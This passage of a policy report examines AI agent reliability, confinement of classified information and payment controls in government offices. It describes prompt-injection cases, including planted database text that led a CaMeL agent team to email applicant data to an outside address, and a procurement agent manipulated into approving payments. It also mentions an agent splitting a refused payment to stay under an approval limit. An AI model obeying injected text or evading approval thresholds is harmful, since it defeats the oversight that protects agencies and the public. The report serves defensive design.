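When each agent's failure rate q is 5 percent, both agents fail on 4.7 percent of tasks, about 19 times what multiplying the two rates would predict. The second agent would catch only about one in twenty of the first agent's errors.

Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since an agent that receives bad work is likely to fail too. But the association fell significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent's model with a different one, so sharing a model also contributes. It did not fall significantly further when the replacement came from another company. An agency that wants an independent check should therefore measure how often two models fail together, rather than assume that a second supplier guarantees independence. The problem isn't confined to language models. Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a study of three conventional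 classifiers whose joint error rate was 3.53 times what would be expected if their errors were independent.

Shared failures make a checker less useful, but they help when every agent in a chain has to succeed. Two independent agents that each succeed 95 percent of the time complete about 90 percent of tasks. If they fail together as often as the Mistral pair, they complete almost 95 percent, because their failures fall on the same tasks. Multiplying individual rates as if the agents were independent therefore underestimates the reliability of such a chain, and it overestimates how much a checker helps.

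An agency can set an upper limit on a chain's failure rate without assuming that its agents fail independently, by adding up the agents' failure rates. If four agents each fail 1 percent of the time, the chain will fail on at most 4 percent of tasks, however their failures are related. This limit is useless for weaker agents, since four agents that each fail a quarter of the time might never all succeed on the same task. Bhardwaj and colleagues get better limits by measuring how often the agents succeed together. On data from a four-stage system, adding four such measurements raised the success rate they could guarantee from 25 to 41 percent, still far below 90 percent.

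Checking an agent's work with a different method helps more than having a similar model review it. Pan and colleagues advise asking whether each stage adds independent evidence. For example, a second agent that only rereads the first one's summary adds little, but a program that recalculates a payment from the original records can catch errors both agents would miss.

### Absolute targets or a human baseline

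The Princeton researchers told NIST in March 2026 that agents working autonomously in critical infrastructure, or wherever failure could be catastrophic, will probably need three to five nines of reliability (99.9 to 99.999 percent). They added that no agent came close. They require less reliability for augmentation, in which a person approves an agent's output before it takes effect, than for automation, in which the output is final. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but can't safely work alone.

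Human review can make up for an agent's errors only if it catches nearly all of them. If an agent is 98 percent reliable and the office using it needs to be 99.9 percent reliable, reviewers have to catch 95 percent of the agent's errors. A commander with a minute to approve each target is unlikely to catch that many. The Princeton researchers say that scientists have barely measured how well people and agents work together.

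The best argument for a strict target is that an autonomous agent works quickly and applies rules uniformly. An agent that misunderstands a new rule can mishandle every claim under that rule on the same day, while a clerk who makes the same mistake mishandles only their own claims until a colleague notices. If the agent is cheap, the office will probably also use it more, which can increase total errors even if the error rate falls. For example, halving the error rate while handling ten times as many cases produces five times as many errors.

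Three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) is a loose target, since one end allows 100 times as many failures as the other. The Princeton researchers don't derive it from a particular harm, the way aviation regulators derived theirs, and they don't say whether it applies per task, per hour or per year. Their evidence that agents fall short comes from benchmarks of difficult tasks, and an agent that fails a fifth of those might do far better on routine forms.

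They also argue that each further nine is so much harder than the last that agents won't get there within a few years without research aimed at reliability. METR is more optimistic, because its 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. On GPT-5's curve, each extra nine shortens the tasks an agent can handle by a factor of about 17. Making up that factor would take a little over two years on METR's long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, or about 14 months at the faster pace of 2025. At those rates, an agent would gain three nines on tasks of a fixed length in roughly four to seven years. But nobody has measured the curve at such high success rates, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend.

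The rival view is that an agency should compare an agent with the people or software it would replace. Suppose staff get 4 percent of a million claims wrong each year and an agent would get 2 percent wrong. An office that waits for 99.9 percent accuracy leaves 20,000 more people a year with a wrong decision than it would if it used the agent, and its queue may be longer. People don't reach 99.999 percent reliability at this kind of work, and conventional software can fail badly, as Britain's Horizon scandal showed. METR's tests contain a similar double standard. METR bases its task lengths only on people's successful attempts, so an agent's 50 percent success rate looks worse than it would next to the human success rate.

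This argument is convincing for common errors that staff can find and correct. It is weaker for severe errors because an agent with a lower error rate may still do more harm. For example, an agent that gets claims wrong half as often as a clerk could still send the whole archive to a stranger in a few seconds, which the clerk couldn't do. A comparison of agents and clerks should therefore use separate rates for each kind of failure and include the people who check the work in both cases.

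An agency could settle the question for a given job by assigning claims at random to staff and to the agent, without carrying out the agent's decisions, and having experts grade both sets without knowing who made each decision. Distinguishing a 2 percent error rate from a 4 percent one takes about 1,100 claims on each side, which a large office could collect in a few weeks. Distinguishing a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 on each side, and few agencies have graded records of their own staff on that scale. For common errors, the human baseline is the better standard because an agency can measure it and act on the result. For the most severe failures, an agency can't establish either the baseline or five nines by trial, so it should limit what the agent can do, for example with the kind of independent safety layer that industrial plants use.

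## Classified information: confining what an agent has read

A leak of secrets is one of the severe failures that an agency can't rule out by running trials. It has to confine the information, so that nothing an agent has read can reach anyone who isn't allowed to know it. Computer scientists wrote strict rules for this in the 1970s and 1980s. Those rules are hard to apply to agents, because a language model draws on everything in its context each time it writes.

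### Levels, need-to-know and compilation

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification in the United States. Information is Confidential if its release could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A clearance lets someone read information up to a certain level, but only if their job requires that particular information, a condition called need-to-know. For example, a transport planner with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read a list of informants.

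The order also requires people who summarise classified documents to copy the markings of their sources onto the summary and list those sources. Since authors mark which portions of a document are classified, an official can write an unclassified summary of a partly Secret file by using only its unclassified paragraphs.

Marking each item separately isn't always enough. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a damaging connection that none of them reveals alone. For example, a fuel contract, a block booking of hotel rooms and a notice of closed airspace might together reveal the date of a deployment. An agent can search thousands of files for such connections in minutes. Nobody can review every combination beforehand, because even 1,000 documents form 166 million sets of three.

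### Why a leak can't be undone

NIST's glossary entry *contamination* defines spillage as the transfer of classified or controlled unclassified information onto a system that isn't authorised to hold it. STIG Viewer's *Information Spillage Response*, a copy of a US government security control, lists the steps an organisation should then take: identify the information, alert the right people through a channel unconnected with the spill, isolate the system, erase the information and look for other systems it may have reached. If an agent caused the spill, that search has to include the agent's memory, its logs, the inputs of any agents it works with and the servers that run the model.

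These steps remove the document from machines, but they do nothing about a person who has already read it. Unlike a bank, which can reverse a mistaken entry because its own ledger determines the balance, an agency can't control what a foreign intelligence service knows, and the agency may never find out whether anyone made a copy. It can sometimes make a leaked secret worthless by changing a password or postponing an operation, but it can't do that for an informant's identity or a submarine's design.

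### No read up, no write down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the best-known model of confinement. It gives every user, program and file a label. In the version used in *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agents, a label consists of a level and a set of categories, such as finance or medical, which can represent need-to-know. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Writing ≥ for "dominates", the two rules are:

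- **No read up:** an agent may read a file only if L(agent) ≥ L(file).
- **No write down:** an agent may write to a file only if L(file) ≥ L(agent).

The second rule stops a program that is allowed to read a secret from copying it somewhere less protected. The rule depends on the agent's current level, which can be lower than its clearance. An agent cleared for Secret can therefore write unclassified emails until it raises its level to open a Secret file. The model also exempts "trusted subjects" from the ban on writing down.

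Bell and LaPadula proved a theorem about their model that many people took as evidence that the model was secure. McLean's 1985 paper, *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, showed that the same theorem holds for a model that lets anyone copy secrets into a public document. The theorem establishes only that a system stays within its rules if it starts within them and every change obeys them. It does not establish that the rules express what people mean by security.

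Noninterference is an attempt to define that meaning directly. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. For an agent that reads a secret h and an unclassified file u, and produces an output O for uncleared readers, the condition is

P(O | h₁, u) = P(O | h₂, u) for all h₁, h₂ and u

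Changing the secret must not change the probability of any output. The condition uses probabilities because a model's output varies even when its input doesn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a slightly weaker version, which doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

### An unclassified summary by an agent that has read a secret

Suppose an agent at Transportation Command has read two files. One is a Secret report that twelve aircraft will arrive at an airfield on 14 March. The other is a contractor's unclassified schedule for repairing the airfield's runway lights, fence and car park. An official asks the agent to write the contractor an unclassified email summarising the schedule.

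An agent that has read about a classified aircraft deployment may reveal it when writing to a contractor working on the runway lights. The most obvious leak is a draft that tells the contractor to finish before the aircraft arrive. If the agent's instructions forbid any mention of the deployment, it may instead write "please treat the runway lights as urgent", which could still hint at the deployment. A filter that searches for secret words will pass that sentence because it contains none.

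It still carries a trace of the secret. Say the agent stresses the lights in 70 percent of drafts when the Secret file describes a deployment and in 12 percent when it doesn't. A spy who reads the contractor's email, and who thought a deployment 10 percent likely, should now put the chance at

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.9) ≈ 39 percent

Noninterference would require the two rates to be equal, which a reviewer cannot determine from one draft. Testers would have to run the agent many times with different Secret files, and they would find only the differences they thought to measure.

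Under Bell–LaPadula, the agent's level rises to Secret when it opens the Secret file, and fixed software then refuses to send the email. The refusal does little harm here, because the task needed only the contractor's schedule. An agent that had never opened the Secret file could write the summary, and it would satisfy noninterference however badly its model behaved. The problem is harder if the official wants the contractor to meet a new deadline because of the deployment. Any useful email would reveal something about the deployment, so someone with the authority to release that information has to decide whether that is acceptable.

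### Why labels fit agents badly

In a conventional program, engineers can often trace which inputs affect which outputs, but every word a model writes may depend on all the text in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a model's output the most restrictive combination of the labels on everything the model has read. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read what the model writes after seeing both.

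This approach is safe but tends to over-classify. A summary of car park repairs becomes Secret because the agent opened a Secret file an hour earlier. If the agent keeps a memory from day to day, its label can rise until it can no longer write anything that most of its users are cleared to read.

Compilation causes the opposite error, in which sensitive information is treated as unclassified. The most restrictive of a thousand unclassified labels is still unclassified, so an agent that pieces together a deployment date from public notices may publish it without breaking either rule. Checking labels can't prevent this unless someone has written an extra rule about that combination. Limiting how much an agent can search also helps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents are attractive targets because of the information they pool, and advise against giving them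 broad access to sensitive data.

### Separate agents for each level

An agency can avoid tracking classification labels inside an agent by running a separate agent for each classification level, with its own network, memory and logs. The Secret-level agent may read unclassified files, but everything it writes stays on the Secret network.

AI models were already doing classified work in 2026. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on plans to move that work to other suppliers' models. This use is hard to reconcile with joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, which recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

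Separation gives the strongest guarantee, but need-to-know categories make it impractical. Three levels and ten categories produce 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible labels, and no agency will run a separate agent for each. Classified networks may also lack tools and models that commercial ones have. According to *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026), the US Air Force is prioritizing automated multi-level security, in which one system handles data at several levels. *enclawed* (2026), a gateway for AI assistants, uses Bell–LaPadula as its main rule, which users can't switch off.

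### Labels that fixed software enforces

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, updates them as the data moves and checks them before each action. Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, apply it to agents. Both put the checks in a policy gate outside the model.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the agent's label low by hiding data from its model. When a tool returns data that would raise the label, the software stores it under a name such as "file 1" and gives the model only the name. The model can call a tool to send "file 1" without reading it, and the software first checks that every recipient is allowed to read it. If the task depends on the file's contents, a second model with no tools can read the file and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

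FIDES can treat such short answers leniently because a yes or no can hardly carry a hostile instruction. Restricting answers this way is a weaker defence for secrets. A one-word answer to "Has the president approved the strike?" can reveal a secret, and twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million.

Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive, since an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects. They settled for explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from flowing directly into a public place but doesn't stop people from inferring secrets from what the agent does. For example, if the agent emails a contractor only when a deployment is coming, the email reveals the deployment regardless of its contents.

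CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads any data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from documents. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks that record before every tool call. A document can influence which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.

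These guarantees can fail when agents work in teams. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted this text into its request to the messaging agent, which followed the planted instruction and emailed the data to that address. Every agent had followed its own rules, but the text had been passed on without the warning that it was untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions, with its labels attached.

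Attacks of this kind, known as prompt injection, motivated most of this research. NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents in November. But secrets can also get out without a hostile instruction. For example, an agent may email a file to the wrong person because it confused two names. A check on who may read the file blocks the email whether an attack or a mistake caused it.

### The cost in completed tasks

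Costa and colleagues measured how much FIDES reduces an agent's performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran this test without attacks. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
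| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES recovered only 8 of the lost points. The loss is smaller with stronger models such as o1, with which FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern for CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their fix for teams lowered those two models' scores by less than one further point.

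Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair because an office would have a person approve every consequential action the unchecked agent took. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent of tasks without any approval, FIDES 50.1 percent and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1 percent. Prudentia does better because it tells the model the rules, so the model can plan with them in mind.

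This is a good argument for labels, but none of these figures measures how much confining secrets would hinder an agent. In its tests, FIDES hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used no confidentiality rules. The effect could be larger in classified work, since intelligence analysts often need to combine sources with different labels, or smaller, if most of their readers hold the same clearance.

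### Human release review

Some information has to move to a lower classification level, and software can't decide when. The US order gives that authority to the official who classified the information, a successor or certain supervisors. In Bell–LaPadula's terms, these people are trusted subjects, and an agent shouldn't be one. Kolluri and colleagues made a similar choice in Prudentia, which can ask a person to vouch for untrusted data but not to lower a secrecy label in general. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so a person has to approve each transmission.

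A reviewer who sees only the draft will find nothing wrong with "please treat the runway lights as urgent". The agent's software should therefore show the reviewer every file the agent opened, which would also supply the list of sources that the order requires. The order also requires a named person behind each marking, so the agency must decide who is responsible for markings an agent makes. Even with the list of files, reviewers will miss some secrets. If they review 10,000 drafts a year, one in 100 contains a secret, and they catch 90 percent of those, ten leaks a year get through. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless drafts also tend to approve the next one without reading it carefully.

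Classified information is easier to confine when the agent's messages follow fixed forms. If the agent must choose each message to the contractor from four standard sentences, the choice reveals at most two bits of information, and an official can review all four sentences in advance.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

Every method so far depends on the files being labelled correctly. In October 2026 the Pentagon decided to try AI for the labelling. Lawrence reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the department six months to begin a small-scale deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. By 24 November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

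According to an Air Force notice from August, hundreds of officials classify information with outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg's memo says, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That could mean a database of officials' decisions or a system that makes the decisions itself. The second would conflict with the 2009 order, which reserves original classification for designated officials. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

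ACME's errors would also affect agents that rely on its labels. If ACME marks a Secret file as unclassified, such an agent can release the file without breaking any of its own rules.

### Over-classifying and under-classifying

Under-classifying can expose a weapon's weakness or a military plan. Over-classifying does less visible harm. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that it can keep information from allies who need it. According to Feinberg's memo, it also slows innovation and erodes public trust. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes.

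If U is the cost of leaving a secret unprotected, O the cost of classifying something harmless, and p the chance that a page is really secret, classifying it is cheaper on average when

p > O / (O + U)

If exposure is 99 times as harmful as needless secrecy, the threshold for classifying a page is a 1 percent chance that it needs protection, and a program that minimised expected harm would classify almost any page with a hint of sensitivity. But under the 2009 order, officials must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, and must choose the lower level when in doubt between two. Somebody at the Pentagon has to set ACME's threshold, and that choice will affect far more documents than any one official's habits do.

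A single accuracy figure would not show that choice. Suppose 5 percent of the 140 million pages need protection, and the system misses 1 percent of those and wrongly classifies 10 percent of the rest. It would expose 70,000 sensitive pages and withhold 13.3 million harmless ones, with an accuracy of about 90 percent. A program that released every page would expose all 7 million sensitive ones, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 95 percent.

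The Pentagon should therefore publish the share of sensitive pages that ACME marks too low and the share of harmless pages that it classifies. It should give separate figures for each level, because marking a Top Secret page as Secret is much less serious than marking it unclassified. It should also publish how often ACME misses planted sets of documents that are secret only in combination, since testing single pages can't reveal this. To judge these rates, readers would need the same figures for trained officials who worked on the same pages without seeing ACME's answers.

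Publishing rates broken down by subject would help a foreign intelligence service work out which files to look for. Overall rates reveal much less, and the Pentagon could restrict the detailed rates to cleared inspectors and congressional committees.

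## Payments: separation of duties, human approval and reversal

A mistaken payment is easier to undo than a leaked secret, because the agency can ask for the money back. Finance offices have long built their procedures on the assumption that anyone who handles money may make a mistake or steal. These procedures also limit the damage an AI agent can do, but some depend on facts about people that aren't true of software.

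### Separation of duties

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for the US Congress. GAO's *An Introduction to Internal Control* describes internal control as the system of rules, processes and procedures that an organisation uses to run efficiently, report accurately and comply with the law. Federal agencies follow GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. The current edition took effect in fiscal year 2026.

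One of these controls is separation of duties (the Green Book calls it segregation), which means no one person controls every key stage of a transaction. Different people request a payment, approve it, send the money and record it. If a manager orders 40 laptops from a company that doesn't exist, the budget officer who must approve the order may ask who the company is. If a cashier sends money to a friend, the bookkeeper's records won't match the bank statement.

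Separation of duties works on people for two reasons. A second person often notices an honest mistake, and a thief needs an accomplice willing to risk a job and a prison sentence. Agents provide much less of either benefit, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and an agent has no job to lose. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice may manipulate both the agent that prepares the payment and the agent that approves it.

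Restricting access still works, because an agent whose account can't send money won't send any, whatever the invoice contains. An office therefore has to give its agents separate accounts and permissions, not just different job titles in their instructions. It also has to check who controls the agents, because an administrator who writes the instructions for both the preparing agent and the approving agent controls the whole payment and could change both sets of instructions to pay a friend.

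### Who answers for a payment

In a US federal agency, a certifying officer confirms that a payment is correct and lawful before the government makes it. Section 3528 of title 31 of the US Code, which derives from a 1941 law, makes this officer responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, for the arithmetic and for the legality of the payment. If a payment is wrong because the certificate was inaccurate, the officer personally owes the government the money. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may excuse an officer who relied on official records and couldn't have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence.

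The certifying officer is still financially responsible for a payment file that an agent prepared, since an agent can't owe money. What counts as reasonable diligence is less clear. Suppose an agent reports that an invoice for $48,000 matches the contract, but the contract sets the price at $43,000. The officer could have found the difference by opening the contract. An officer who read only the agent's summary would have a weak case for relief, even though the office bought the agent so that officers wouldn't have to read the contract. If the contract record was wrong, the officer's case would be much stronger.

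Section 3521 already lets the head of an agency have staff audit a statistical sample of vouchers instead of every one, though the Comptroller General can cap the dollar amount of the vouchers this covers. An officer who follows the procedure in good faith isn't liable for errors in unexamined vouchers, provided the agency tries diligently to recover the money. An agency could sample the files that AI agents prepare in the same way, which would also give it an estimate of how often the agents are wrong.

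Neither section covers the people who supply and configure the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and identify who owns the risk in their policies.

### The errors agencies already make

Federal agencies made very large payment errors before they had AI agents. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that 15 agencies estimated $186 billion in improper payments across 64 programmes in fiscal year 2025, $24 billion more than the year before. An improper payment is one that an agency shouldn't have made, or that it made in the wrong amount. Overpayments accounted for $153 billion of the total (GAO, 2026).

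The $186 billion total for FY 2025 includes payments with too little paperwork to tell whether they were right, according to *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* by CRFB, a Washington budget research group. In most overpayments, only a small part of the money was wrong. The total therefore doesn't measure how much the government could save. It also leaves out some programmes, such as Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which spent about $16.5 billion that year and reported no estimate.

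The total is therefore a poor baseline for judging an agent. An agency needs an error rate for the kind of payment the agent handles, with payments that lack paperwork counted separately from payments to the wrong person.

Agencies made these improper payments under standards that already called for separation of duties. Four officials can each perform their duties correctly and still overpay a claimant who didn't report a new job, because all four rely on the same application form. An agent that only reads the same form faster won't prevent that error, but one that checks another source, such as payroll data, might.

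### A procurement agent with too much access

The joint guidance from May 2026 describes an imaginary organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. The table lists each step of the scenario and the control that fails there.

| What happens | Control that fails |
|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts | Separation of duties, and least privilege (giving an account only the access its task requires) |
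| Staff review the agent's permissions only when they first deploy it | Authorisation of each action |
| Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output | Checks when one agent hands work to another |
| An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the workflow and inherits the agent's access | Vetting and isolation of outside components |
| The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval of high-impact actions |
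| No alarm goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything | Monitoring, and records of who started each request |

Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy: a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its authority for them. The agent's excessive access does the most harm here. If the agent had been able to draft contract changes but not approve payments, the attacker would have had to defeat another control to get any money. Better logs alone would only have helped investigators afterwards. The same access is dangerous even without an attacker, because an agent that confuses two suppliers could change the wrong contract and then make payments under it.

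The guidance recommends splitting such an agent into roles, which it suggests calling Reader, Orchestrator and Actuator. In a finance office, the Reader could extract the supplier, amount and bank account from an emailed invoice without access to payments. The Orchestrator could plan the work, and the Actuator could send payments without ever reading suppliers' emails. An instruction hidden in an invoice would then reach only the Reader, which can't make payments.

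A false bank account number would still pass from the Reader to the Actuator, because it looks like ordinary data. A policy gate should therefore check the number against a supplier register that another team maintains and no agent can edit.

### Identity and permission for each payment

Many agents log in as the people they work for. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that this makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's in every audit log. Its members reported that some insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those agents approves a false claim, investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent or the adjuster was responsible. In government payments, the same uncertainty could cost a certifying officer money.

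NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. A log can then record that agent 12 prepared a payment on behalf of a particular official. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

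An agent also needs permission for what it is about to do. Software usually proves permission with a token, a string of characters issued by a login server. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it and may allow far more than one payment. NIST points to newer standards that allow much narrower permissions. A token could, for example, allow only one payment of $43,000 to supplier 118 for invoice 7731, before 5 p.m. today. Another standard ties a token to a secret key held by the agent, so a thief can't use a stolen copy.

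The policy gate has to check permissions at every request. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a customer-support system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has taken over its scheduling tool uses the stale permissions to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Some of the design is still unsettled. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit its access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Access is easier to limit for payments than for most work, because a finance office knows beforehand what a valid payment looks like.

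These controls don't ensure that the amount is right. An agent using only permissions it properly holds can still charge or refund the wrong sum, which is the most common violation on τ-bench. The gate should therefore calculate the amount itself, or at least run a three-way match, which releases a payment only if the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree.

### A payment that goes out twice

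Suppose an agency owes a supplier $43,000 and every check has passed:

1. The agent asks the payment system to send the money, and the system sends it.
2. The connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent.
3. After 30 seconds the scaffold stops waiting and tells the model that the request timed out.
4. The model produces the same request again, and the payment system sends another $43,000.

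The agent can't tell a request that never arrived from one that succeeded but whose confirmation was lost. Retrying is right in the first case but costs $43,000 in the second. If an agency makes 500,000 payments a year, one request in 2,000 times out, and the money has already moved in 40 percent of those cases, an agent that always retries will make 100 duplicate payments a year, totaling $300,000 at an average of $3,000 each. That agent would still pass a test of fault robustness that only checked whether the supplier got paid.

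The standard remedy for duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The payment system stores the key with the result. When another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result and sends no money. It has to save the key and the payment together, because a crash between the two steps would again allow a duplicate payment. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the system should refuse the request and alert someone.

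Fixed software should create the key, because a model might generate a new one for each attempt. A random key for each request also fails if a second agent processes the same invoice, or if the first agent restarts without a record of the payment. A key built from the supplier and invoice number works in both cases. For regular payments such as rent, the key also needs the month, or the system will treat February's rent as a repeat of January's.

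Duplicate payments can still get through. If the payment system deletes keys after 24 hours, an agent that retries on Monday can repeat a payment that timed out on Friday. A supplier may also send one bill under two invoice numbers. The hardest case is when an agent switches to another tool after a timeout and pays by card, because the card system has no record of the key. The agency should keep one register of paid invoices and make every payment method check it.

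An agent can also look up the status of the first payment before it retries, but this is safe only if the answer is final. A bank that processes payments in batches may have accepted the request without listing it yet, so the agent may need to wait after a "no payment found" result.

### What the agency can get back

After making a wrong payment, an agency can make a compensating transaction, which is a new transaction that offsets the earlier one. It might reverse the transfer, ask for a refund or deduct the money from the supplier's next invoice. The original payment stays in the ledger, and the agency recovers its money only if the recipient still has it and can be made to return it.

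How easily a mistaken payment can be recovered depends on the payment method and the recipient. Nacha, which writes the rules for the main US network for routine bank transfers, gives senders five banking days to reverse a duplicate, but the reversal can fail if the account is empty. A transfer through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is final once completed. A regular supplier will probably accept a deduction from its next invoice, but a fraudster may have moved the money through several accounts within minutes, and a bankrupt company may never repay it.

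Reversal also does little to fix errors that hurt the recipient. If an agent wrongly stops someone's benefits, the office can pay the arrears a month later, but that won't undo an eviction in the meantime. A claimant who spent an overpayment in good faith may be unable to repay it.

A holding period prevents some of this by leaving time between approval and payment, during which staff can cancel. Suppose checks find each error after an average of four days, and are equally likely to find it on any day. If an error is still in the queue, the chance of finding it within t days is

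P(found) = 1 − exp(−t/4)

A one-day hold would stop 22 percent of errors, a three-day hold 53 percent and a week's hold 83 percent. These figures assume that someone checks the payments during the hold. If the office normally learns about mistakes from suppliers who received the wrong sum, a hold only means that those suppliers complain later.

US agencies generally have 30 days to pay a supplier's invoice before they owe interest, so holding a payment for a few days costs little. Someone who needs emergency housing money can't wait those few days. An office can release those payments without a hold and check them more thoroughly beforehand.

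### A thousand approvals a day

Agencies usually rely on human approval when an action is hard to reverse. The joint guidance recommends it for high-impact actions and says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when it applies. But the reviewer's attention limits how much approval helps.

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments a day, 1 percent of them wrong, and a person must approve every payment. The reviewers then receive ten wrong payments a day.

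| Share of errors caught | Wrong payments sent per day | Wrong payments sent per year (250 working days) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 125 |
| 80% | 2 | 500 |
| 50% | 5 | 1,250 |
| 20% | 8 | 2,000 |

At 30 seconds each, the approvals take one person just over eight hours. Opening the order, the delivery record and the invoice for each payment might take five minutes, or 83 hours in total, which would need about eleven people. An office that bought an agent to save labour will be tempted to choose the 30-second approval. With an average payment of $3,000 and a catch rate of 80 percent, the certifying officers would approve $6,000 in wrong payments every working day.

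Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors with an agent than without one, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. In an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The task was a laboratory simulation, so the effect may differ in size for invoices. But a payment reviewer sees 99 correct files for every wrong one, and so has plenty of time to form the same habit.

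NIST warns of a related problem, consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" to keep work moving. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login prompts until the person approves one. NIST argues that such approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide. The log records that an official approved the payment, but the official may not have read the request.

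An agency can estimate how often its reviewers catch errors by planting payments it knows to be wrong and blocking them later in the process so that no money leaves. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. Planting also makes errors more frequent, which may keep reviewers alert. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a $4 million payment for stationery may still miss a transposed digit.

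The other way to improve the catch rate is to send reviewers fewer files. Ordinary code can reject every payment that fails the three-way match, and the office can set its review threshold according to how much an error would cost. A dollar limit on each payment is easy to evade, even by accident. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent whose $48,000 payment is refused might split it into five payments of $9,600. The approval check should add up payments to the same supplier before it applies the limit.

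NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance instead of approving each one individually. A finance officer could approve a list of 200 payments together after closely checking the few unusual ones. The gate would have to tie the approval to the exact amounts and bank accounts on the list, and cancel it for any payment the agent changes afterwards.

### A second agent as the checker

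A second agent doesn't get tired and can open every contract. The joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person when the stakes are high. The extra agents add less if their failures are correlated. Agents in a team may also leave problems to each other, as Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams*.

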